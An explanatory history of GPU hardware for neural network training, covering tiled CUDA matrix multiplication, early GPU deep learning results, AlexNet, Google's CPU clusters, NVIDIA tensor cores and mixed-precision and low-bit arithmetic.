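In 2004, Fatahalian and colleagues found that shaders could not get data fast enough during matrix multiplication. NVIDIA's *CUDA Programming Guide Version 1.0* (2007) used matrix multiplication as its worked example, and the standard solution uses shared memory.

Each block computes one square tile of the result, with one thread per entry. The tile depends on several full rows of the first matrix and several full columns of the second, which are usually too long for shared memory. The block therefore works through them in pieces. Here is a 2 by 2 tile of a larger product, with lines that mark the pieces:

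$$\left(\begin{array}{cc|cc}1&2&0&1\\3&1&2&0\end{array}\right)\left(\begin{array}{cc}2&0\\1&3\\\hline 1&1\\0&2\end{array}\right)=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\7&3\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&8\\9&5\end{pmatrix}$$

A block of four threads calculates it like this:

1. Each thread copies one number from the left piece of the first matrix and one from the upper piece of the second into shared memory.
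2. The threads wait at a barrier until all eight numbers are there.
3. Each thread multiplies its row of one piece by its column of the other, using only shared memory, and keeps the sum. The four sums are 4, 6, 7 and 3.
4. The threads wait at a second barrier, so that none of them overwrites a number that another still needs.
5. They repeat these steps with the remaining two pieces, add 0, 2, 2 and 2 to their sums, and write the results to the card's main memory.

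If each thread had fetched its own row and column, the four threads would have read 32 numbers from main memory. The tiled version reads 16, because two threads use each number. With 16 by 16 tiles, 16 threads use each number, so memory traffic falls by a factor of 16.

In their course slides, *Programming Massively Parallel Processors*, Kirk and Hwu (2009) calculate how tiles affect the speed of the G80, the first chip that could run CUDA. The chip had a peak rate of 346.5 billion FLOP per second and a memory bandwidth of 86.4 billion bytes per second. Without tiles, each multiply-add, which counts as two FLOP, needs two four-byte numbers from memory, or 4 bytes per FLOP. Memory bandwidth then limits the chip to 21.6 billion FLOP per second, and the program they tested reached about 15 billion. With 16 by 16 tiles, the same bandwidth supports 345.6 billion FLOP per second, just under the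 peak.

Two such tiles use only 2 kilobytes of shared memory, so several blocks fit on a multiprocessor, and one can calculate while another waits for data. Tiles of 32 by 32 would halve the memory traffic again, but with one thread per entry they would need 1,024 threads, twice the maximum for a block.

The tiled programs that Kirk and Hwu measured stayed below 100 billion FLOP per second because main memory was no longer the only limit. Each multiply-add still reads two numbers from shared memory, which is fast but still takes time, and the threads also execute instructions for addresses and loops. Faster programs have each thread compute several entries so that it can reuse numbers in its registers, the storage next to the arithmetic units. This is the 8 by 8 block idea that shaders could not use in 2004.

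### Learning without labels

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng wanted to train deep belief networks with 100 million weights. The published examples they found had between 1.6 and 3.8 million. A deep belief network learns from unlabeled data, one layer at a time. Each layer learns to represent its inputs well enough to reconstruct them, and its outputs become the training data for the next layer.

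For a single layer, one update works as follows. The program multiplies the inputs x by the weights and applies the sigmoid, which gives each hidden unit a probability. It sets each hidden unit h to 1 or 0 at random with that probability. It then runs the layer backward, multiplying the hidden units by the same weights to get a reconstruction of the inputs, and computes the hidden units again from the reconstruction. Finally, it adjusts the weight between input i and hidden unit j:

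$$w_{ij}\leftarrow w_{ij}+\eta\left(\langle x_ih_j\rangle_{\text{data}}-\langle x_ih_j\rangle_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

The angle brackets stand for averages over the batch, and η sets the step size. A weight grows if its input and hidden unit are active together more often with the real data than with the reconstruction, and it stops changing when the two averages match.

For a batch of examples, these steps take five matrix products, three to compute the units and two to compute the averages. An update therefore takes about 10 FLOP per weight per example, compared with 6 for ordinary training.

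Each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, so Raina and colleagues could not simply split the examples among many computers and combine the results at the end. They had to parallelize the work within each update, which suited a GPU.

### Twelve to 72 times faster

The Stanford researchers compared an NVIDIA GeForce GTX 280 with the dual-core 3.16 GHz CPU in the same computer. The CPU program used Goto BLAS, a highly optimized matrix library that was faster than ATLAS in their tests. Each batch contained 192 image patches, and the GPU times include all data transfers.

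The next table gives their times for a million examples. The last two columns convert these times to billions of FLOP per second, at 10 FLOP per weight per example.

| Model | Weights (millions) | CPU, seconds | GPU, seconds | Speedup | CPU rate | GPU rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.6 | 497 | 38.6 | 12.9 | 12 | 153 |
| Fully connected | 4.2 | 2,987 | 184 | 16.2 | 14 | 228 |
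| Fully connected | 37 | 93,586 | 1,376 | 68.0 | 3.9 | 268 |
| Fully connected | 45 | 125,381 | 1,726 | 72.6 | 3.6 | 261 |
| Overlapping patches | 28 | 32,236 | 3,415 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 83 |
| Overlapping patches | 54 | 65,235 | 6,435 | 10.1 | 8.2 | 83 |

The model with 45 million weights took 29 minutes on the GPU and almost 35 hours on the CPU. Raina and colleagues wanted to use tens of millions of examples, which would have taken weeks or months on the CPU.

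They attribute the higher speedups to larger matrices, which give the GPU more blocks to run while others wait for memory. That accounts for only part of the increase. Between the models with 4.2 and 45 million weights, the GPU's rate rose by about 15 percent, while the CPU's fell to a quarter of its earlier level. If the CPU had stayed at 14 billion FLOP per second, the largest speedup would have been about 19 times. Something other than arithmetic must have slowed the CPU program on the large models, since it needed 24 seconds for every batch of 192 examples.

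The size of the matrices matters much more in the overlapping-patch models, where each group of 192 hidden units sees only a 24 by 24 pixel patch. The 28-million-weight model has 256 patches, each with its own matrix of 576 by 192 weights. With 16 by 16 tiles and a batch of 192, the hidden units of one patch fill 144 tiles, fewer than five for each of the card's 30 multiprocessors. In the largest fully connected model, the hidden units fill 8,256 tiles. With so few tiles per patch, a multiprocessor soon runs out of other work while it waits for memory, and the program has to start hundreds of small products instead of a few large ones. The GPU's rate fell by two thirds, and the speedup fell to about 10.

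Even so, the patch design made the 100-million-weight goal practical. Raina and colleagues estimate that training a four-layer network of nearly that size took about a day instead of several weeks.

### Why the weights stay on the card

Raina and colleagues copied the starting weights to the card's memory once and read the trained weights back only when training finished. In between, they sent the card training examples in large groups. Steinkraus and colleagues had organized their shader program in a similar way.

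The largest model's weights take up 180 megabytes at four bytes each, while a batch of 192 examples takes up about 3 megabytes. Moving the weights to the GPU and back for every batch would send over a hundred times as much data across the bus as moving only the examples. NVIDIA's guide recommends running even steps that parallelize poorly on the GPU if this avoids a transfer.

To show how slow transfers are, Raina and colleagues report that multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, of which computing took only 0.5 percent. That share can't be right, because doing the required 2 billion FLOP in a tenth of a millisecond would take 20 trillion FLOP per second, more than twenty times the card's peak of 933 billion. They may have timed only the start of the calculation, since a CUDA program can continue on the CPU while the GPU is still working. Even at its peak rate,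 the card would need 2.1 milliseconds, so computing took at least a tenth of the total, more than twenty times the reported share. Transfers could still have taken most of the time.

### Intel's objection

By 2010, researchers were reporting GPU speedups of 10 to 1,000 times for many kinds of programs. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010) tested such claims in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*. They worked at Intel, which had a commercial interest in the result. They tuned 14 calculations that suit parallel hardware for both a GTX 280 GPU and a four-core Intel Core i7-960 CPU, and found that the GPU was on average only 2.5 times as fast.

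The results varied by task. The GPU was about 15 times as fast at detecting collisions between objects, where it could use its texture hardware, but the CPU was faster at sorting and at one part of a physics simulation. In matrix multiplication, the GPU was 3.9 times as fast, reaching 364 billion FLOP per second compared with the CPU's 94 billion. In convolution, it was 2.8 times as fast. These comparisons favor the GPU because Lee and colleagues left out the time taken to transfer data to the card.

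Lee and colleagues attribute the larger speedups in earlier work mainly to poor CPU programs, and in some cases to weak CPUs, such as laptop chips. For one fluid simulation, an earlier group had reported that a GPU was 114 times faster than a CPU. Lee and colleagues rewrote the CPU version to use all the cores, process several numbers per instruction and read memory in a better order, which reduced the GPU's advantage to a factor of 5. Memory bandwidth then limited both chips, and the GPU had between four and five times as much.

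Their measurements also show how much GPUs had improved since 2004. The matrix product reached 39 percent of the GTX 280's peak, compared with at most 19 percent for the earlier shader programs. The GTX 280's peak of 933 billion operations per second counts an extra multiplication alongside each multiply-add, which a matrix product does not use. Without that multiplication, the peak is 622 billion, and the matrix product reached 59 percent of it. The CPU reached 92 percent of its own peak.

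According to TechSpot, NVIDIA spokesman Andy Keane responded within days, pointing out that Intel had tested a previous-generation GPU instead of Fermi, NVIDIA's new design. The GTX 280 was two years old by then, while Lee and colleagues describe their CPU as Intel's latest.

Keane also argued that ordinary developers rarely get the full speed of a multicore CPU, because tuning for it "remains in the realm of experts," while hundreds of CUDA applications were running 10 to 100 times faster. HotHardware's *Intel, NVIDIA Slug It Out Over CPU vs GPU Performance* accepted some of his other points but thought this one undermined his case. Keane's argument does support much of Intel's claim, because if good CPU code is rare, a large speedup partly reflects bad CPU code. Fast GPU code also took expertise, as the tiled matrix product shows.

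The dispute matters less for neural networks, because experts had already written the matrix libraries for both kinds of chip. By Lee and colleagues' standard, a perfectly tuned program on the Stanford group's dual-core CPU might have reached about 46 billion FLOP per second. The GPU, at 261 billion, would then have been between five and six times as fast. That is far less than 72 times, but it would still cut a month of training to less than a week.

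### Records on image benchmarks

Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, used CUDA at the University of Bonn to train convolutional networks. Each thread block kept a strip of one image, 70 pixels wide and 8 high, in shared memory and applied eight kernels to it at once, rather than unrolling the images into large matrices.

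The kernels were 8 by 8 and moved two pixels at a time, so each pixel lay under 16 kernel positions. With eight kernels, the block used each pixel 128 times after loading it once. For each step down the image, it replaced only two rows of the strip. Arithmetic replaced memory bandwidth as the limit on the program's speed.

On one of their largest networks, a training pass took 34.1 milliseconds per image on a GeForce GTX 285 and 3,751.8 milliseconds on the CPU, so the GPU was 110 times faster. The CPU program used only one of four cores. Using all four, along with instructions that process four numbers at once, could have made it up to 16 times faster and reduced the GPU's advantage to about 7 times. The GPU's advantage would probably have stayed above that, because the compiler may already have used some of those instructions and no program gets the full benefit of such changes.

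Scherer and Behnke tested their method on NORB, a collection of stereo photographs of toys. After 360 passes through the 24,300 training examples, their network misclassified 8.6 percent of the test images. They did not claim that this was a record.

The records came from a group at IDSIA, a research institute in Switzerland. In *Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Ciresan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained large fully connected networks on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and reached an error rate of 0.35 percent. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, Ciresan, Meier and colleagues (2011) reported that the best result by anyone else was 0.4 percent and seven years old.

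That is a difference of about five mistakes on the 10,000 test digits. The method was more surprising, because the networks had no convolutional layers and the training algorithm was decades old. Ciresan and colleagues credit the result to many large layers, a great many slightly deformed copies of the training digits, and graphics cards that made it possible to train on all of them.

Updating the weights after every image kept arithmetic intensity low, so much of the GPU's benefit probably came from its memory bandwidth.

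In 2011, the year before AlexNet, Ciresan, Meier and colleagues turned to convolutional networks in *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*. They matched their own earlier error rate of 0.35 percent on MNIST and set records on two collections of photographs, with 19.51 percent on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small color pictures, and 2.53 percent on NORB. Training on NORB took five passes through the data.

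## AlexNet on two gaming cards, 2012

In 2012, a network trained on two gaming cards won the best-known image recognition contest by a wide margin. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the network, now known as AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built at the University of Toronto. Ciresan and colleagues had already set records with convolutional networks on GPUs, but on small images with few classes.

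The contest used photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labeled images from the web. Each team received 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each test photograph, and the organizers counted an error if the correct category was not among them.

| Entry | Error rate |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, one network | 18.2% |
| Average of five such networks | 16.4% |
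| Average of seven networks, two with extra training images | 15.3% |
| Runner-up | 26.2% |

AlexNet's 15.3 percent error rate came from combining seven networks. Two of them had first trained on a larger release of ImageNet, with 15 million images in 22,000 categories. ImageNet's official results list the other five as a separate entry, which would have won without the extra images. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, trained simple linear classifiers on hand-designed descriptions of local patterns in the image.

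### Splitting the network between two cards

AlexNet has 60 million weights, in five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it on two GeForce GTX 580 cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each, and they write that this memory limited the size of network they could train on one card.

Training AlexNet took an estimated 2 gigabytes before any working space, which left little room on a 3-gigabyte card. The weights take up only 240 megabytes at four bytes each, but training also stores a gradient for every weight and a running total of its recent updates (momentum), which brings the figure to 720 megabytes. The layers' outputs must also stay in memory for the backward pass. AlexNet has about 650,000 neurons, so a batch of 128 images produces 333 megabytes of outputs, and their gradients take up the same amount. Smaller steps between the layers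 nearly double the memory for outputs and their gradients.

Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of each layer's kernels or neurons on each card. The cards could read and write each other's memory without going through the CPU, but this still took time, so the cards exchanged data only at certain layers. The next table, calculated from the layer sizes, shows how many of each layer's inputs were on the other card.

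| Layer | Inputs on the other card, per image | Did the cards exchange them? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (convolutional) | 34,992 | No |
| 3 (convolutional) | 21,632 | Yes |
| 4 (convolutional) | 32,448 | No |
| 5 (convolutional) | 32,448 | No |
| 6 (fully connected) | 4,608 | Yes |
| 7 (fully connected) | 2,048 | Yes |
| 8 (fully connected) | 2,048 | Yes |

In layers 2, 4 and 5, each kernel took input only from the outputs on its own card. This cut traffic between the cards in the forward pass to less than a quarter of what full connections would have required. It also halved the number of inputs to each kernel, which halved the arithmetic in those three layers and reduced the whole network's by more than a third.

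Splitting the network across two cards affected what it learned. In every run, the first-layer kernels on one card were mostly insensitive to color, while those on the other mostly responded to it.

Krizhevsky and colleagues tested the benefit of the second card by training a one-card network with half as many kernels in most of the convolutional layers. Its error rate was 1.2 percentage points higher than the two-card network's, and it took slightly longer to train. They note that the comparison favors the one-card network, which was more than half the size of the two-card network.

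### Speed and electricity

Training took five to six days for one network, during which the cards went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times.

The rule of 6 FLOP per weight doesn't work for AlexNet, because its five convolutional layers hold about 4 percent of the weights but account for about 92 percent of the arithmetic. Based on the layer sizes, the forward pass takes about 1.4 billion FLOP per image, and a full training step takes about 4.1 billion. Training on 108 million images therefore takes roughly 450 quadrillion FLOP.

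The two cards together must have averaged 0.9 to 1.0 trillion FLOP per second over the five to six days of training. HEXUS lists a peak of 1.58 trillion for one GTX 580, so the two cards ran at about 30 percent of their combined peak. The Microsoft shader program of 2005 had reached about 2 percent utilization.

A CPU could have done the same calculations. The four-core Intel chip in the 2010 comparison of GPUs and CPUs reached 94 billion FLOP per second in matrix multiplication. At that rate, training one network would have taken at least 55 days.

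Nobody published a measurement of the electricity used, but the cards' power rating allows an estimate. *NVIDIA's GeForce GTX 580* (Smith, 2010), a review from the day the card went on sale, gives a thermal design power of 244 watts and a price of $499. Two cards drawing a combined 488 watts would use 59 kilowatt-hours in five days and 70 in six.

This estimate covers one network and only the graphics cards. The cards probably drew less than their rated power for part of the time, but the rating is for the standard 1.5-gigabyte version, and the 3-gigabyte version may have drawn slightly more. If the rest of the computer used 200 watts, the total would be 83 to 99 kilowatt-hours.

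Training the winning entry used much more energy than training a single network. Five of its networks would have required about 290 to 350 kilowatt-hours for the cards alone. The two that trained on 15 million images would have added to that, as would the experiments that led to the final design.

### Google's 16,000 cores

At the time, Google was training much larger networks on CPUs. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with 1 billion weights in three days, using 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores. They presented the paper, *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, at a conference in 2012.

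The network was an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its inputs and so needs no labels. Le and colleagues trained it on still images from 10 million YouTube videos, then looked for single neurons that responded to particular objects. The best neuron for faces distinguished them from other pictures with 81.7 percent accuracy, compared with 64.8 percent for always answering "no face". They also found neurons that responded to cats and human bodies.

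Dean, Corrado and colleagues, in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (2012), explain that Google chose CPUs because a GPU gave little speedup when the network did not fit in its memory, which was typically less than 6 gigabytes. A billion weights take up 4 gigabytes, and the program also needs memory for gradients and outputs.

Google's software, DistBelief, spread each copy of the network over 169 machines, so that each machine held only about 6 million weights. It also trained five copies at once on different parts of the data. The copies shared their progress through parameter servers, machines that store the current weights. Each copy fetched the weights, computed a gradient from 100 images and sent it back, and the servers applied it without waiting for the other copies. A slow machine therefore delayed only its own copy, though some gradients were slightly out of date when they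 arrived. Dean and colleagues had little theory to show that using these gradients was safe, but it worked well in practice.

Adding machines to one copy of a network brought diminishing returns. An image network with 1.7 billion weights ran just over 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one, so each machine contributed about 15 percent of what it could do alone. A speech network with 42 million weights was fastest on eight machines, where it ran 2.2 times as fast as on one. With more than eight, the extra communication slowed it down.

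Even so, Google's cluster could be faster than a GPU on a network that fit in GPU memory. Dean and colleagues trained the speech network to the same accuracy in less than a tenth of the time one GPU took. This shows that a company with enough CPUs could train quickly without GPUs. It doesn't show which was cheaper, because they set no limit on the number of machines and their fastest method ran 200 copies of the network.

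### The same experiment on three machines

Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with GPUs in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*. One of them worked at NVIDIA and the rest at Stanford. COTS stands for "commodity off-the-shelf," meaning hardware that anyone could buy. Each server had four GeForce GTX 680 gaming cards with 4 gigabytes of memory per card.

| | Weights | Machines | Processors | Training time |
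|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | 1 billion | 1,000 | 16,000 CPU cores | 3 days |
| Coates and colleagues | 1 billion | 3 | 12 GPUs | A couple of days |
| Coates and colleagues | 11.2 billion | 16 | 64 GPUs | About 3 days |

The main obstacle was the connection between servers. If every GPU holds a complete copy of a network with 250 million weights, or 1 gigabyte, computing a gradient takes milliseconds per image, but sending it to another server over ordinary Ethernet takes at least 8 seconds. Coates and colleagues used InfiniBand, a fast network from supercomputing that carries up to 56 gigabits per second and can send a gigabyte in about 0.14 seconds.

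They also reduced the amount of data sent between GPUs. All the GPUs worked on the same batch of 96 images, each handling one region of every image. With four GPUs, for example, each would handle a 100 by 100 pixel quarter of a 200 by 200 image. A neuron in this network takes input from only a small window of the layer below and doesn't share its weights with neurons elsewhere, so its weights can stay on the GPU that handles its region. The GPUs only have to exchange values near the borders, where some windows extend into a neighboring region. Splitting the network this way also removed the memory limit that had deterred Google from using GPUs, since twelve cards have 48 gigabytes between them.

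The small windows also slowed the calculation. Because every neuron had a different window, the calculation was no longer one large matrix product, and the first GPU program reached only 300 billion FLOP per second on cards capable of more than 1 trillion. Coates and colleagues changed the network so that blocks of neurons shared a window. Each block then became an ordinary matrix product, and the main calculations ran at 700 to 885 billion FLOP per second.

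For the face test, Coates and colleagues used a network with 1.8 billion weights, whose best neuron reached 88.2 percent accuracy. Their network with 11.2 billion weights did slightly worse, at 86.5 percent, and was also worse at recognizing cats and upper bodies. They concluded that they could now train larger networks than they knew how to use.

Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, drew a much-repeated comparison from this work in *Accelerating AI with GPUs*, that 12 GPUs matched 2,000 CPUs. This vendor's figure implies that one GPU matched about 167 CPUs, far more than the factor of about four that Intel had measured in matrix multiplication.

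The chips' arithmetic speed cannot explain such a gap. At the speeds Coates and colleagues measured, twelve GPUs do about 10 trillion FLOP per second. If Google's cores were as fast as those in Intel's test, 16,000 of them could have done about 376 trillion. Most of that capacity must have gone unused, or Google's run did far more calculations. The two groups used different training procedures, and neither timed an identical job on both systems. The comparison shows mainly that a few tightly connected machines can replace a large, loosely connected cluster. That was the more useful finding for a university, which could afford three servers but not 1,000.

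### How much of AlexNet's success came from the hardware

The hardware alone does not explain why AlexNet won. Any team could have bought the same cards for about $1,000, and every team had the same 1.2 million photographs.

Krizhevsky and colleagues give the ReLU function most of the credit within their design. In a small test network, ReLU reached a given training error in a sixth of the steps an older function needed. They write that they could not have experimented with such large networks without ReLU. If AlexNet benefited as much as the test network, ReLU saved about as much time as the two GPUs did.

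Other techniques kept the network from memorizing its training images. The program randomly cropped and mirrored each photograph to make up to 2,048 versions of it. The CPU prepared these while the GPUs worked on the previous batch. Another technique, dropout, switched off a random half of the neurons in some layers at every step, so the network could not depend on particular neurons. Dropout also roughly doubled the number of training steps, which might have made it impractical on slower hardware.

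The training photographs mattered at least as much as the graphics cards. The textbook chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, from Dive into Deep Learning, points out that a network with 60 million weights quickly memorizes a collection of around 10,000 images, the size of some earlier benchmarks. It credits the breakthrough to both data and hardware. In an epilogue to a 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky and colleagues call the labeled dataset the "essential missing ingredient." The timing supports this view, since researchers had trained convolutional networks on GPUs for several years before 2012, but most computer vision specialists changed their methods only after the ImageNet result.

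Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet only on GPUs, so it can't establish that GPUs suited deep learning better than any other hardware then available, as Peddie claims in *Part III* of a history of AI hardware. Google's speech results show that a large CPU cluster could be faster.

The GPUs made it practical to train networks repeatedly. At 55 days per network, training the five similar networks in the winning entry would have taken nine months on a four-core CPU, not counting failed attempts. On two gaming cards, it took about a month. Three researchers at a university could therefore try designs that would otherwise have required a company's data center.

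### From published code to a standard tool

Krizhevsky and colleagues also published their GPU code, cuda-convnet, along with files that specified a network's layers and settings. Fast GPU code for convolution was difficult to write, as the first attempt by Coates and colleagues shows. With cuda-convnet, a researcher who owned a suitable NVIDIA card could start from working code and change the network.

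In 2014, NVIDIA released cuDNN, a library of tuned GPU routines for common neural network operations such as convolution. Programmers could call these routines, as they had long called BLAS for matrix products, instead of writing their own for each new generation of chips.

Most researchers used cuDNN through frameworks, which are programs that take a description of a network, work out the backward pass and run the calculations. Caffe, from the University of California, Berkeley, was an early one, followed by Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch. Framework users could train on a GPU without learning CUDA. Huang wrote that all the major frameworks had NVIDIA acceleration, and *vDNN* (2016) reported that almost every group that trained neural networks was using GPUs. Memory still limited the size of the networks, as it had for AlexNet.

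Google also changed direction. *Google DistBelief paper* (2017), a blog post on the CPU system DistBelief, notes that TensorFlow could spread training over several GPUs and DistBelief could not.

This software made it harder for other chips to compete. Peddie writes that the frameworks TensorFlow, PyTorch and MXNet supported CUDA first and other systems later. New methods therefore usually worked on NVIDIA hardware before any other, which gave researchers a reason to buy it and framework developers a reason to keep supporting it first.

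Intel ran into this problem with Xeon Phi, a family of processors with dozens of CPU cores on one chip. Intel aimed the first version, in 2012, at scientific computing. In 2017 it sold a new version for training neural networks, Knights Mill, with faster arithmetic on short number formats. To use it, researchers had to adapt their programs to Intel's own library, and few had a reason to spend the time. Peddie considers the lack of software a main cause of its failure. Another weakness was that Intel had added the new arithmetic to an existing CPU design instead of building one around matrix multiplication. Xeon Phi left the market in 2020.

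## NVIDIA's tensor cores, 2017 to the present

NVIDIA began adapting its GPUs to neural networks in 2017, when it released the V100, a data-center GPU with 640 tensor cores. These circuits only multiply small matrices and add up the results. Before that, researchers had spent more than a decade adapting neural networks to chips designed for graphics.

### One instruction, 64 multiply-adds

An ordinary arithmetic unit in a GPU does one multiply-add per clock cycle. A tensor core takes three 4 by 4 matrices and computes

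$$D=AB+C$$

Each of the 16 entries of matrix D is the sum of four products and one entry of matrix C, so computing D takes 64 multiply-adds. Each V100 tensor core does all 64 in one clock cycle, according to NVIDIA (2017).

The matrix C lets a program build a large product piece by piece, as the tiled CUDA program did. In the earlier example with a 2 by 2 tile, C would hold the first sums (4, 6, 7 and 3) and D would hold the final sums (4, 8, 9 and 5).

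Few researchers have to write code for this, because NVIDIA added tensor core routines to cuDNN and to its matrix library, cuBLAS.

The V100 runs at up to 1.53 billion cycles per second, so its tensor cores have a peak of 640 × 64 × 2 × 1.53 billion, or 125 trillion FLOP per second. Its 5,120 ordinary units reach 15.7 trillion with 32-bit numbers. In practice, researchers who tested several ways of programming the tensor cores reached 83 trillion, two thirds of their peak, according to e-science.se.

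NVIDIA advertised that the V100 trained networks twelve times as fast as the P100, its previous data-center GPU. That figure compares 16-bit arithmetic on the V100 with 32-bit arithmetic on the P100. With 16-bit arithmetic on both chips, the gain was sixfold. This was still a large improvement for one generation, especially since both chips had a thermal design power of 300 watts.

### The energy cost of an instruction

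Arithmetic accounts for a small part of the energy that a processor uses on an ordinary instruction, because the chip also has to fetch the instruction, decode it and collect the numbers it needs. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally (2023), who is NVIDIA's chief scientist, puts this overhead at 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a GPU instruction, twenty times the 1.5 picojoules used by a 16-bit multiply-add. CPUs are much less efficient. Dally gives 250 picojoules for one instruction on an ARM CPU, about 8,000 times the energy of adding two 16-bit whole numbers.

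The GPU's overhead stays the same when an instruction does more arithmetic. The last column of this table divides the total energy by the number of multiply-adds:

| Instruction | Multiply-adds | Arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead (picojoules) | Total per multiply-add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single multiply-add | 1 | 1.5 | 30 | 31.5 |
| Inner product of four pairs | 4 | 6 | 30 | 9 |
| 4 by 4 matrix product | 64 | 110 | 30 | 2.2 |

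With the matrix instruction, each multiply-add takes a fourteenth of the energy. Part of the saving comes from reading fewer numbers. Sixty-four separate multiply-adds would read 128 numbers to multiply, while the matrix instruction reads 32 and uses each four times.

Dally's figures are for an old manufacturing process, and a current chip uses less energy for every item in the table, so the ratios matter more than the absolute values.

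By these figures, a chip that gave up programmability, and with it all instruction overhead, would use 110 picojoules for the matrix product instead of 140, a saving of about a fifth. The gain may be larger in practice. According to an estimate in Stanford lecture slides (2024), a special matrix unit in Xavier, an NVIDIA chip for cars, was about twice as efficient as the V100's matrix instruction.

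Fetching data can take far more energy than fetching instructions. In Dally's list, a 16-bit multiplication takes 1.1 picojoules. Reading a 32-bit number takes 5 picojoules from a small memory on the chip and 640 from main memory, which is enough energy for about 580 of those multiplications. Tensor cores don't reduce the number of main-memory reads, so programs still need tiles and large batches.

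### Mixed precision, step by step

The V100's tensor cores can multiply only 16-bit numbers, but in 2017 most researchers trained with 32-bit ones. The 16-bit format has one bit for the sign, five for the scale and ten for the digits. Its largest number is 65,504, and its smallest positive number is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. Just above 1, its numbers are about 0.001 apart. Training had failed in 2005 on ATI's 24-bit card, whose numbers were much closer together, so switching to 16 bits without other changes would not have worked.

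Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, described a method that uses 16-bit numbers for most of the work and 32-bit numbers where they matter. They worked at Baidu and NVIDIA. One training step goes like this:

1. The GPU keeps a master copy of the weights in 32 bits and makes a 16-bit copy of it for this step.
2. In the forward pass, the tensor cores multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the products in 32 bits. The GPU rounds only the finished sums to 16 bits for storage.
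3. The program multiplies the error, or loss, by a constant such as 1,024. By the chain rule, this makes every gradient in the backward pass 1,024 times as large. The technique is called loss scaling.
4. The GPU runs the backward pass, again with 16-bit products and 32-bit sums.
5. The program converts the weight gradients to 32 bits, divides them by 1,024 and updates the master copy.

Suppose a batch has 10,000 examples. For each example, the gradient of one output is 0.00000001, and a certain weight multiplies an input of 10. The gradient for that weight should be 10,000 × 10 × 0.00000001 = 0.001. But 0.00000001 is less than half of the smallest positive 16-bit number, so the GPU rounds it to zero for every example, and the weight's gradient is also zero.

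With loss scaling, each of the 10,000 gradients is about 0.00001, which the format can store with a small rounding error. The products add up to 1.025, and dividing the sum by 1,024 gives 0.001001, very close to the right answer.

That sum has to be kept in 32 bits. Each product is about 0.0001, and a 16-bit running total would stop growing at 0.25. The next number a 16-bit format can store is about 0.25024, so adding 0.0001 rounds back to 0.25.

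Finally, suppose the weight is 1 and the step size is 0.1, so training should subtract 0.0001. The nearest 16-bit number below 1 is about 0.9995, so a 16-bit weight would round back to 1, as in the example of ATI's card. The 32-bit master copy moves to 0.9999, then 0.9998, then 0.9997, at which point its 16-bit copy changes to 0.9995.

Narang and colleagues tested training without these safeguards. When they updated the 16-bit weights of a Mandarin speech recognizer directly, its accuracy was 80 percent worse than with 32-bit training. With a master copy, its accuracy matched that of 32-bit training. An object detector failed to train without loss scaling, but with a scaling factor of only 8 it scored 77.1 percent, compared with 76.9 percent for 32-bit training. Six image classifiers, including AlexNet, needed no loss scaling and finished within 0.3 percentage points of their 32-bit accuracy.

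Some mixed-precision networks did slightly better than the 32-bit ones. The difference may be due to chance, because results in the translation experiments varied noticeably between runs with identical settings.

The method also saves memory. Keeping two copies of the weights takes 50 percent more space than a single 32-bit copy, but the stored results of the forward pass, which usually take up much more space than the weights, shrink by half. Narang and colleagues found that total memory use roughly halved.

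If the scaling factor is too large, gradients exceed 65,504 and become infinite, and a single update with them ruins the weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a way to adjust the factor automatically. The program starts with a factor such as 32,768, skips the update and lowers the factor whenever it finds an infinite gradient, and raises the factor again after enough steps without one. Some gradients may vanish even with a large factor. In a demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), all the gradients in a network's first layer vanished without scaling, and more than a third still vanished with a factor of 65,536.

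Many programs now avoid the need for loss scaling by using bfloat16, another 16-bit format. It has eight bits for the scale, as many as the 32-bit format, so it covers almost the same range. That leaves only seven bits for the digits, so the gap between neighboring values just above 1 grows to about 0.008, and 32-bit master copies of the weights matter even more. The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI says that training in bfloat16 alone often works for short fine-tuning runs with large updates, but that 32-bit master weights are essential for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

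### Down to 8 and 4 bits

Shorter numbers mean less data to move and much less energy per multiplication. A multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so its energy use grows roughly with the square of their length. In Dally's list, multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules, and multiplying two 8-bit ones takes 0.2.

Chip designers can use the savings to do more calculations at once. According to Tirumala and Wong (2024), one H100 multiprocessor does 2,048 multiply-adds per clock cycle with 16-bit numbers, or 4,096 with 8-bit numbers. Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, doubles both figures and can also do 16,384 with 4-bit numbers. A V100 multiprocessor did 512, all with 16-bit numbers.

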